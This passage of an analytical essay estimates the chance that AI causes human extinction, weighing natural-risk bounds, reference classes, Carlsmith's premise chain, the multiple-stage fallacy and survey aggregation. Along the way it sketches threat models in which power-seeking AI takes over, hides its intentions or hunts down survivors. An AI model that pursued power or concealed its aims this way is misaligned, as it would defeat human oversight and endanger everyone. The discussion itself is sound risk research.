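Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat any higher rate as almost impossible. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they consider higher rates unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the limit further. A yearly risk p gives a risk per century of 1 − (1 − p)^100, or about 100p when p is small.

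| Length of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. They are based on how likely our survival record would be at a given rate, which is different from how likely that rate is given the record, so someone with independent evidence of a high natural risk could believe in a rate slightly above the one-in-ten limit. But nobody could reasonably believe in a natural risk of 5 percent per century, because the chance of surviving 2,000 such centuries is about 3 in 10^45.

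### Only survivors can look back

Observer selection, the problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the Brookhaven collider, also affects this record. If a species needs a long time to produce scientists, its scientists will find a long record of survival however dangerous their world has been.

To measure the effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step to their model. After a species appears, it must acquire language, writing, science or whatever else it needs to date its own remains. They first assumed that this happens by chance at a constant yearly rate. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the strictest limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

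The correction is small because, in a very dangerous world, only species that develop science early produce scientists at all. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and that science typically takes a million years to develop. The few species that develop science before dying out will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists will find a survival record of roughly that length. A record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

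In two other versions of the model, the step becomes more likely over time or is split into several stages, and the bias usually remains limited. It becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If no species could have scientists before its 200,000th year, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least 200,000 years, so we could not infer the risk from that record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version because it requires near certainty that science could not have developed early. They think it would be "exceptionally overconfident" to put the chance of early science below one in 200 million. They also point out that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

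Other species provide a further check, because the survival of an ancient mammal had little bearing on whether humans would later be around to study extinction. The highest fossil-based estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 0.02 percent chance of extinction per century. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometers wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more common, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people can survive them. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

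The case for a tiny natural extinction risk is therefore strong. But it supports a tiny total risk only if the past 200,000 years are a good guide to the next hundred.

### When should the count begin?

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on the choice of period. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability every year, and that before seeing any evidence a person considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n years without the event, the probability that it happens at least once in the next m years is

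m / (n + m + 1)

There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100. If n is the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.04 percent. If n is the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons in 1945, it is about 47 percent. Both calculations use the same rule and the same fact that humans have never gone extinct, yet one result is more than a thousand times the other.

The higher figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption, which has consequences so implausible that nobody should start from it. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance that the event happens in the first year. Applied in 1945, the rule would have put the chance of extinction by 2026 at 81 in 82, or almost 99 percent. It also gives any technology invented today an almost 99 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, whether it is a weapon or a kitchen appliance.

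Humanity's survival over the 81 years since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk is far below 5 percent per century. If the risk had been 5 percent per century, humanity would have had about a 96 percent chance of surviving to 2026. At 0.01 percent per century, survival would have been almost certain, so the outcome barely favors the lower figure. Applying the one-in-ten standard from the natural extinction paper to these 81 years rules out only risks above about 2.8 percent per year, or 94 percent per century.

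The lower figure is based on a much better record, but applying it to 2026 means assuming that this year is like any other in human history. For most of those 200,000 years nobody could have started a nuclear war or engineered a virus, and nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence. Anyone who uses the full record to put AI risk at 0.04 percent is assuming the disputed claim that AI adds almost nothing to the older dangers.

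### Reference classes for AI

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff argued in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) that superhuman AI, though unprecedented, belongs at least loosely to several classes of events with a measurable record, whereas some critics hold that extinction by AI has no reference class. He estimated how often extinction, or something comparable, occurred in five of these classes.

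| Reference class | What he measured | Average over 50 years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | other species that die out because of them | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | chance of human extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | near 0 to 59% |
| AI systems to date | chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from past incidents | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
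| Known extinction threats | asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

He weighted the averages by his own judgment, giving less weight to estimates that largely repeated each other. Across the classes, he gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the others. He gave the AI incidents little weight because there were too few deaths to extrapolate from and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data.

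The species class uses the familiar comparison of humans facing AI to animals facing humans. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after people reached their part of the world. Freitas-Groff knew of no other great ape that had driven a species to extinction, so he also averaged the human figure over more species. Dividing it by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6 percent, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent. The estimate therefore ranges from 0.1 to 50 percent, depending on which animals count as comparable to a superhuman AI.

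He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. People took thousands of years to kill off the large animals. At that speed, an AI would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. But if its effects depended on how much computing it did, it might do as much damage in that time as humans did in their whole history. He gave the two possibilities equal weight.

Freitas-Groff's estimate for inventions depends heavily on how he grouped them. He listed past technologies that a reasonable observer might have feared would end humanity. None did, so the estimate comes from the number of inventions, n, and a starting assumption, which together give 1/(2 + 2n). Nine broad categories give 5 percent, while about 80 separate inventions give 0.6 percent. With Laplace's starting assumption, nine categories would give 9 percent. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his figures for inventions as upper limits,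 since they ignore everything else known about human survival.

He concludes that a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His averages run from about 0.03 percent (geometric) to about 4 percent (ordinary), and most of that gap comes from the method of averaging. As with the two biased coins, the ordinary average is correct if the weights stand for the chance that each class is the right guide. Most of the 4 percent then comes from the species class, and someone who trusted only that class would start at 6.7 percent. Several of these figures assume that superhuman AI already exists, so they would be lower for anyone who doubts that it will arrive by 2070.

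Critics of this method call it reference-class tennis, because each side can counter the other's class with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person needs for a high or a low figure. He describes his work as rough and invites readers to adjust the results. He concludes that AI risk is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, although most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50 percent. On these comparisons, AI is far more likely to take over much of the world than to kill everyone, as his estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control are much higher than those for extinction, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent.

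### Doomsdays that did not arrive

Like prophecies of the end of the world, warnings of mass starvation have a poor record. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), which introduced a new forecast with a very precise date, found that earlier warnings of population outgrowing the food supply had been wrong whenever they gave a date.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. They proposed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, benefit from greater numbers because they can communicate and cooperate. In their model, growth speeds up as the population rises, and the population N depends on the number of years τ left before a critical date:

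N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

As τ approaches zero, N approaches infinity. The best fit put the critical date in late 2026, and the paper's title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. The typical error was about 7 percent. The date seemed to become more certain with time. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and its authors to within about ten.

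The paper also relied on humanity's good record. Technology had kept up with population for more than a hundred generations, so the paper projected that it would do so for at least three more. It therefore dismissed the fear of famine and concluded that the great-great-grandchildren of people then alive would be "squeezed to death" instead.

UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found that von Foerster's equation was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts into the 1980s, and that the real population began to fall behind it around 1993. But the growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s, before the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, the best-known book of the overpopulation scare, in 1968. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine and hygiene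 had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, and that families then chose to have fewer. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

It is hard to judge how badly this forecast failed. Von Foerster and colleagues predicted what would happen if growth continued as before, and Time reported that von Foerster did not expect it to. They called for the birth rate to fall by about half, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Origo's explanation doesn't require it, but some of the fall may be due to people who took such warnings seriously. If so, the warnings may look mistaken partly because they helped to prevent the disaster.

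Observer selection affects this record too. Every past prediction of extinction has failed, but nobody would be alive to list them if one had come true, so the list would look the same whether the risk had been high or low. Failed predictions of famine are better evidence, because people would have survived a famine and written about it. These failures show that intelligent people can fit a trend well and miss the change that ends it. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that AI will keep improving until it kills everyone, but also the assumption that humanity's long run of survival will continue.

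### Why speculative risks can look larger

The population scare also appears in a more careful argument for expecting AI risk to shrink. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022), Ben Garfinkel observed that the dangers that most worry people who study existential risk are often the hardest to analyze. Climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, while people who study AI risk rely on abstract arguments, loose analogies and the behavior of systems that may differ greatly from future ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord himself called AI the most speculative of the major risks.

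Garfinkel imagines someone who hears of a plausible new danger and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it leads to existential catastrophe by default. If the danger can be studied, there is about a 90 percent chance that study will make the person less worried. If it can't, their estimate will stay near 10 percent. After some years, the dangers that nobody can study will seem the most worrying, even if they are no worse than the others. He thinks someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb* might reasonably have given a 10 percent chance that overpopulation was a major risk.

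Garfinkel does not use this as an argument for lowering estimates of AI risk now. In a comment under his post, he compares the situation to two slot machines. Each has a 90 percent chance of being a type that never pays and a 10 percent chance of being a type that always does. A player looks up the first machine's model number and learns that it almost certainly never pays. The second has no markings, so the player should still give it a 10 percent chance of paying. Learning its type would probably lower that estimate, but a 90 percent chance of falling to 0 and a 10 percent chance of rising to 100 still average out to 10. Similarly, a person can expect to look too worried in hindsight without being overconfident today.

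The fact that overpopulation proved minor is therefore little reason to lower the starting figure. If 10 percent of such dangers turn out to be major, any one of them has a 90 percent chance of proving minor. If the rate is 1 percent, that chance rises to 99 percent, which is only 1.1 times as high, so the overpopulation case favors the lower rate by only that factor.

The choice of starting figure matters much more. One commenter thought that the estimated risk would later fall to around 1 percent for about 99 percent of initially worrying ideas, and rise to near certainty for the rest. This gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2 percent. Garfinkel answered that his 10 percent applies only to the few most plausible dangers, and that something like the collapse of honeybee populations deserves less than 1 percent from the start. Another commenter argued that a technology more powerful than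 humans is worrying enough by itself to make 50 percent a reasonable starting figure. Even Garfinkel's 10 percent, which is for existential catastrophe, could mean less than 5 percent for extinction if fewer than half of such catastrophes would kill everyone.

### What a new technology changes

The natural extinction rate limits only the natural part of the total risk. If nature contributes at most 0.1 percent per century, a total of 5 percent has to come almost entirely from human activity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that their limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and they warn against using it to dismiss the risks from biotechnology or artificial general intelligence.

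The paper's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was between 0.03 and 0.05 percent, more than four times the paper's strictest limit on the natural risk. The same numbers can also support a low estimate, because a hundred consecutive years as dangerous as 1962 would carry a total risk of between 3.3 and 4.9 percent, which is below 5 percent. But one in a thousand is only an assumption. If one nuclear war in a hundred would cause extinction, the total would be between 28 and 39 percent.

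Humanity's record is relevant even to new dangers because it shows how hard people are to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. People's efforts to understand the threat and respond would also have to fail. Famine, cold and disease have never wiped out humanity, so an AI disaster that worked only through them would probably leave survivors.

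AI might be different, according to Freitas-Groff, because killing every person by accident is difficult, but a system that pursues goals could do it deliberately. Unlike an asteroid, such a system could search for survivors. If it had a reason to remove all humans and the means to find them, the fact that people survived earlier disasters would be poor evidence about its chances of success.

The case for treating AI as more dangerous than earlier inventions depends on what goals AI systems might have and what they might be able to do. Their novelty alone is very little evidence, since every invention on Freitas-Groff's list was once new and none has caused human extinction. Pointing out that AI is unprecedented removes one argument for a low figure, but a pessimist who wants to defend a high one still has to explain how people would come to build a dangerous system, why it would act against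 them and how it would kill everyone. Each of these steps has its own probability.

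## Does breaking the risk into steps give a low figure?

Extinction by AI would take several events in a row. Someone has to build a powerful enough system, the system has to act against people, and people have to fail to stop it. Anyone who finds the whole story too hard to judge at once can put a probability on each event and multiply. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

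Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events having happened. Someone who puts each one at 50 percent gets 12.5 percent from three events and about 3 percent from five. Pessimists distrust the method because it can easily give a figure below 5 percent even when the forecaster isn't confident about any single step.

### Six premises and 5 percent

The best-known calculation of this kind came from Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith divided the question of how likely people were to lose control of AI by 2070 into six premises. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

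| What has to be true by 2070 | Credence, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
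| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance that humanity would permanently lose power if AI systems had already done as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. The 40 percent is therefore not his estimate of the overall chance that AI takes over.

Although the product is close to 5 percent, it gives little support to a lower estimate. AI could take power even if some of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which would put his estimate above 5 percent. The product also includes a 35 percent chance that nobody can build these systems by 2070. Someone who is sure that they can be built by then, but shares his other credences, would get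 7.9 percent. However, Carlsmith was estimating existential catastrophe, which doesn't have to mean extinction, because AI systems might take power largely peacefully and leave people alive. If half of these catastrophes killed everyone, his 5.1 percent would imply a 2.6 percent risk of extinction.

Small changes to the credences also have a large effect on the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people know their own opinion about future incentives to within ten points. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he found plausible, he got totals of about 1 and 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

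In May 2022, 13 months after publishing the report, he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives no new credences for the premises, but they need not have changed much. The total reaches 10 percent if each of the first five rises by a seventh (from 65 to 74 percent, for example, or from 40 to 46).

### Five chances to avoid disaster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A blogger who reviewed the book replied that several things could prevent this, and that all of them would have to fail for everyone to die. The blogger put the risk at 2.6 percent.

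| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the rows above have failed | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI makes failed attempts at something terrible, and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

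This works well as an argument against near certainty. Someone who thinks each of the five safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing still puts the chance of catastrophe at only 59 percent. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares have to be extremely confident that every safeguard will fail.

The reviewer's 2.6 percent estimate covers only misaligned AI, so it is much too low as an optimist's estimate of the total risk from AI. The reviewer separately puts the risk of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8 percent. If the two risks don't overlap, they come to more than 10 percent. Extinction alone could still be under 5 percent, since both figures include futures in which people survive but are permanently disempowered.

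The reviewer also worries about disagreeing with Carl Shulman, a respected researcher on AI risk whose estimate is about 20 percent, and wonders whether odds of 10 to 1 against Shulman's figure would be too confident. Weighting 20 and 2.6 percent by those odds gives an average of 4.2 percent, while odds of 5 to 1 give 5.5 percent.

One reader replied that a 5 percent risk is like rolling a twenty-sided die with a skull on one face, and that the reviewer had just switched to a forty-sided die, which no sane person would roll either. The reviewer largely agrees, and compares humanity's situation to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. This dispute is about how much risk is acceptable and doesn't affect the calculation.

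The two rows on alignment are more open to challenge. If ordinary training has failed to give AI acceptable goals, that suggests alignment is hard, so better methods are less likely to work too. The reviewer says that each chance assumes the others have failed, but gives 70 percent in both rows. Cutting the chance for better methods to 42 percent raises the total risk to 5 percent. An AI that had defeated those methods might also be good at hiding its intentions, which would make an early failed attempt less likely. With 40 percent for better methods and 40 percent for a shutdown, the total is 7.8 percent.

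### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities until the event looks unlikely. Carlsmith takes the charge seriously and lists several ways it could apply to his own report.

Breaking the risk into steps can give too low a figure, partly because people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a catastrophe takes four steps, each with a 90 percent chance if AI is hard to control and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Someone who thinks hard and easy are equally likely will give each step 50 percent when looking at it alone, and multiplying these gives 6 percent. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82 percent chance. The third and fourth have chances of 89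 and 90 percent if the steps before them have happened. Multiplying these three chances by the first step's 50 percent gives the correct total of 33 percent.

The number of steps can also distort the total. Many people hesitate to assign more than 80 percent to anything in the distant future. Four steps at 80 percent each give a total of 41 percent, while fourteen give 4.4 percent. An optimist could get from the first total to the second without changing the story, by splitting "people fail to stop the AI" into failures by its developers, its users, the police, the army and so on. Done properly, the split would leave the total unchanged, because the army is much more likely to fail if everyone else already has.

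To test for this, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He admits that this is weak reassurance, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep all his numbers consistent.

He also points out that some events do require many things to happen. A tennis player with an even chance in each of seven rounds has less than a 1 percent chance of winning the tournament, so multiplying steps to reach a low figure is not always a fallacy. Guessing the total directly can also lead to error, because it can hide how many conditions the total depends on. A critic of a low figure therefore has to name a step whose probability is too low given the steps before it, or describe another route to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

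### The same device in reverse

Pessimists can also break the question into steps and get a high figure. Suppose humanity survives only if careful developers reach superintelligence first, their alignment methods work, less careful rivals stay behind, no government misuses the result, and this situation lasts. If each condition has a 70 percent chance, the chance of survival is 17 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 83 percent. A person who knew nothing and gave every condition 50 percent would put catastrophe at 98 percent if given six requirements for survival, but at under 2 percent if given six requirements for catastrophe.

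These totals can't all be right. When Carlsmith rewrote his premises as statements about how things might go well, the chance of avoiding catastrophe came to about 95 percent, consistent with his original estimate. But in his version humanity is safe if any one premise is false, while in the pessimist's version it is lost if any one requirement goes unmet.

Suppose a careless company releases a dangerous system. Other companies or governments might contain it, but the pessimist's list counts the release as a catastrophe. If only half of the failures at each of the five stages are fatal, the chance of catastrophe falls from 83 to 56 percent. If one in ten is fatal, it falls to 14 percent. So a pessimist who offers such a list has to show both that the failures are likely and that people couldn't recover from each one.

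Optimists need to take the same care with successes. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* raises the problem that people might contain one dangerous AI and then lose to the next. Suppose a reader takes the 40 percent chance of a permanent loss of power from Carlsmith's table but pictures only one takeover attempt. With three independent attempts, each with a 40 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent, and the total risk rises from 5 to 10 percent. Carlsmith worded the premise to cover all such systems together, but a reader who borrows his numbers can easily miss this.

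### A chain followed by a discount

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) used a chain only as a starting point. He worked through eleven possible reasons to reject AI doom from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on the subject. For instance, he gave a 15 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at all important mental tasks won't arrive by 2040, and a 20 percent chance that researchers can solve the alignment of superintelligence. Together, his answers implied a 30.63 percent risk of doom.

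He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because a group of superforecasters put the risk at 0.12 percent, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials don't act as if they expect to die. The result was 2.76 percent, so his estimate was low much more because of other people's opinions than because of the chain.

Robins multiplied the probability by these numbers but should have multiplied the odds. Robins calls the numbers Bayes factors, which is another name for likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if doom is coming divided by its probability if doom isn't, and the rules of probability require multiplying the odds by it. A probability of 30.63 percent is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8 percent.

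At his starting point the mistake changes the result by about one percentage point, but for a pessimist the error would be much larger. As a commenter observed, his method can't produce a total above 9 percent, even for someone certain of doom, because the three factors multiply to 0.09. With the odds calculated correctly, someone who started at 90 percent would end at 45 percent.

Robins also treats the three factors as separate evidence. The superforecasters knew that old prophecies had failed and probably took this into account, so he may be counting the failures twice. Another commenter, who works in government, thought he greatly overrated what senior officials know about new risks. Removing the factor of 0.6 for developers and officials raises the corrected figure from 3.8 to 6.2 percent. Removing the factor for superforecasters instead raises it to about 17 percent. A person who accepts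 all of his steps could therefore get a figure above or below 5 percent, depending on whose opinion they trust.

### Many safe worlds and a few deadly ones

Carlsmith's premises reappear in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the essay that put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6 percent. Bates, a health economist by background, searched two forums for step-by-step models and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews that put new numbers on his premises. Bates therefore turned a version of those premises into a survey. Forty-two people interested in AI risk answered it, and the survey asked them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence.

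Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7 percent. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2 percent. Bates reached 1.6 percent by accounting for how much the respondents disagreed. A computer assembled 5,000 chains, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half of the chains gave a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent of them gave a risk of 50 percent or more. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3 percent. The method came from a paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord tried to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. Open Philanthropy later named Bates among the winners of its 2023 contest for work that might change its views on AI.

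Many chains give a low figure because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent. Adding a final answer of 100 percent leaves the result at 1.3 percent.

Picking the answers separately also breaks up opinions that belong together. Suppose a pessimist answers 90 percent to all six questions and an optimist answers 10 percent to all six. Their totals are 53 percent and one in a million, which average 27 percent. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average total is 1.6 percent. Most of the mixed chains combine high answers to some questions with low answers to others, which neither respondent did. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

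In the real survey, though, the mixing distorted the result less than this. Bates later calculated each respondent's own total, averaged those in the same way as the simulated chains, and got 2.3 percent, not far from 1.6. The same respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2 percent, ten times as much. This gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, although a few extreme answers account for some of it. When Bates left out the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the 1.6 percent rose to around 7 percent.

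### The median and the mean

Even if the survey were perfect and most possible worlds had a very low risk, the ordinary average would still be the right credence, as with the two biased coins. That average can be far above the median. For example, suppose a catastrophe has three steps, each depending on a different unknown fact. Each step has either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of happening, with both equally likely, which gives eight equally likely worlds.

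| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

In half of these worlds the risk is under 1 percent. The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth worlds in order of risk, is 4.5 percent. The mean is 12.5 percent, and more than nine of those percentage points come from the one world where everything is likely to go wrong.

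If a million people lived in each of these eight worlds, about a million of the eight million would experience the catastrophe, which matches the mean. They could correctly infer from the median that their own world is probably safer than average, but the median isn't the probability that they will die.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent comes from the geometric mean of the odds in each chain, which, like the median, gives little weight to the few very dangerous worlds. Rheingans-Yoo, whose comment supplied the earlier example of the two biased coins, separated the claim about the spread of risks from the claim about which average to use. He reads the results as giving a 33.2 percent chance that the risk is below 1 percent and a 7.6 percent chance that it is above 35 percent. Even if every other world were safe, that 7.6 percent chance would make the average risk at least about 2.7 percent.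 Anyone who accepts the results as their own beliefs therefore cannot also have a credence of 1.6 percent, and should use the ordinary average, the 9.65 percent given earlier.

The two-coin example is flawed because it took the geometric mean of the probabilities. Using the odds, as Bates did, gives the correct 50 percent. But the odds method also fails in a less symmetrical case from the same discussion. Someone's chance of winning a bet is either 1 percent or 49 percent, with both equally likely. They gain $80 if they win and lose $20 if they don't. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a 9 percent chance of winning, which makes the bet look bad. The true chance is 25 percent, and a person who took many such bets would gain an average of $5 on each.

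Bates's method is partly defensible, because geometric averages of odds have done well at combining forecasts from different people, and the data came from a survey. But most of the 5,000 chains aren't anyone's forecast, since each can mix the answers of up to six people. Combining the respondents' opinions should start with the overall risk that each of them believes in. Bates also did this, using the same kind of average, and got the 23.2 percent from the direct question.

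The claim that most worlds are low-risk also depends on how someone divides the possibilities. A 10 percent risk could mean an even chance of living in a world with a 9.9 percent risk or one with a 10.1 percent risk. It could also mean a 90 percent chance of a world with a 0.1 percent risk and a 10 percent chance of one with a 99.1 percent risk. Someone who uses the second description can say that we very probably live in a safe world, even though the overall risk is 10 percent in both cases. The division is useful only if the worlds differ in some way that people could discover.

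Bates gives a good example of such a difference in reply to a commenter. A house buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder explains that an electrician named Smith wired some of them badly, and that those houses have a 50 percent chance of fire while the rest have about a 1 percent chance. For the average to be 10 percent, Smith must have wired roughly one house in five. The buyer's house is probably one of the safe ones, but the buyer should still put the chance of a fire at 10 percent until they find out who did the wiring.

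## What evidence about AI could justify a low figure, or rule one out?

The house buyer who started at 10 percent can drop to about 1 percent on learning that someone other than Smith did the wiring. The odds of a fire fall from 1:9 to 1:99 because this discovery is 11 times as probable if the house will stay safe as if it will burn. Someone who starts with a 10 percent credence in extinction by AI needs equally strong evidence to reach 1 percent. The table lists the likelihood ratios required from several starting points.

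| Starting credence | Ratio needed to reach 5% | Ratio needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 for safety | 99 for safety |
| 25% | 6.3 for safety | 33 for safety |
| 10% | 2.1 for safety | 11 for safety |
| 1% | 5.2 for danger | none |
| 0.1% | 53 for danger | 10 for danger |

Evidence with a ratio of 11 is hard to find. If an observation is almost certain in worlds where humanity survives, it favors safety by at least 11 to 1 only if it has at most about a 9 percent chance in worlds where AI kills everyone. The politeness of today's chatbots is much weaker evidence, because a world twenty years from disaster could easily have polite chatbots now. If half of the worlds where AI kills everyone have them, the ratio is about 2, which lowers an estimate of 10 percent to slightly more than 5 percent.

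Weak evidence can add up. Three observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 to 1, combine to give almost 11 to 1, provided that each is just as informative to someone who already knows the others. A hundred tests in which one model refuses to help build a weapon are much closer to one observation than to a hundred.

Raising an estimate from 1 percent to 5 takes evidence that is about five times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, and many people seem to have given the alarm of Coxon and Hubinger at least that much weight. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that most coverage assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, objects more narrowly that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions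 About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses his objection. An engineer who trains models has good evidence about how fast they improve, but much less about whether a virus could reach every island. If there is an 80 percent chance that engineers would be this frightened in a doomed world and a 40 percent chance in a safe one, their fear raises an estimate of 1 percent to only about 2 percent.

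Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, thinks a group of superforecasters who put extinction by AI this century at 0.38 percent are probably closer to the truth than forecasters with much higher figures. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she also thinks predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless". Someone starting at 0.38 percent would need evidence favouring danger by about 14 to 1 to reach 5 percent. A person with no clue has little reason to demand evidence that strong, so her preference for the low figure must rest on some view about AI or about forecasters.

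### How capable could AI become?

The best argument for a low figure over the next ten years is that nobody will have built a superintelligence by then. Talking Points Memo quotes Marcus as disagreeing with Coxon about timing and calling his account of what AI will do soon exaggerated, though Marcus still finds the warning plausible. Others doubt that superintelligence would be as powerful as pessimists assume. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, has argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join Harvard's school of government, is relatively unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence. Casper's suggestion that the ceiling on intelligence might not be that high is one of the main points of dispute in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*.

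Casper still supports a pause in AI development because he fears that a few companies will hold enormous power while everyone else grows feeble. Someone with his views could put the risk of extinction below 5 percent and the risk of existential catastrophe well above it.

The fullest recent argument over capability is between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He argued first that they rest on the idea that intelligence is a single quantity of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is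 a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Pinker had discussed this before, in emails that Hanania published. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania recounts suggesting to him that arguments over IQ have led people to picture all minds, living and artificial, on one scale.

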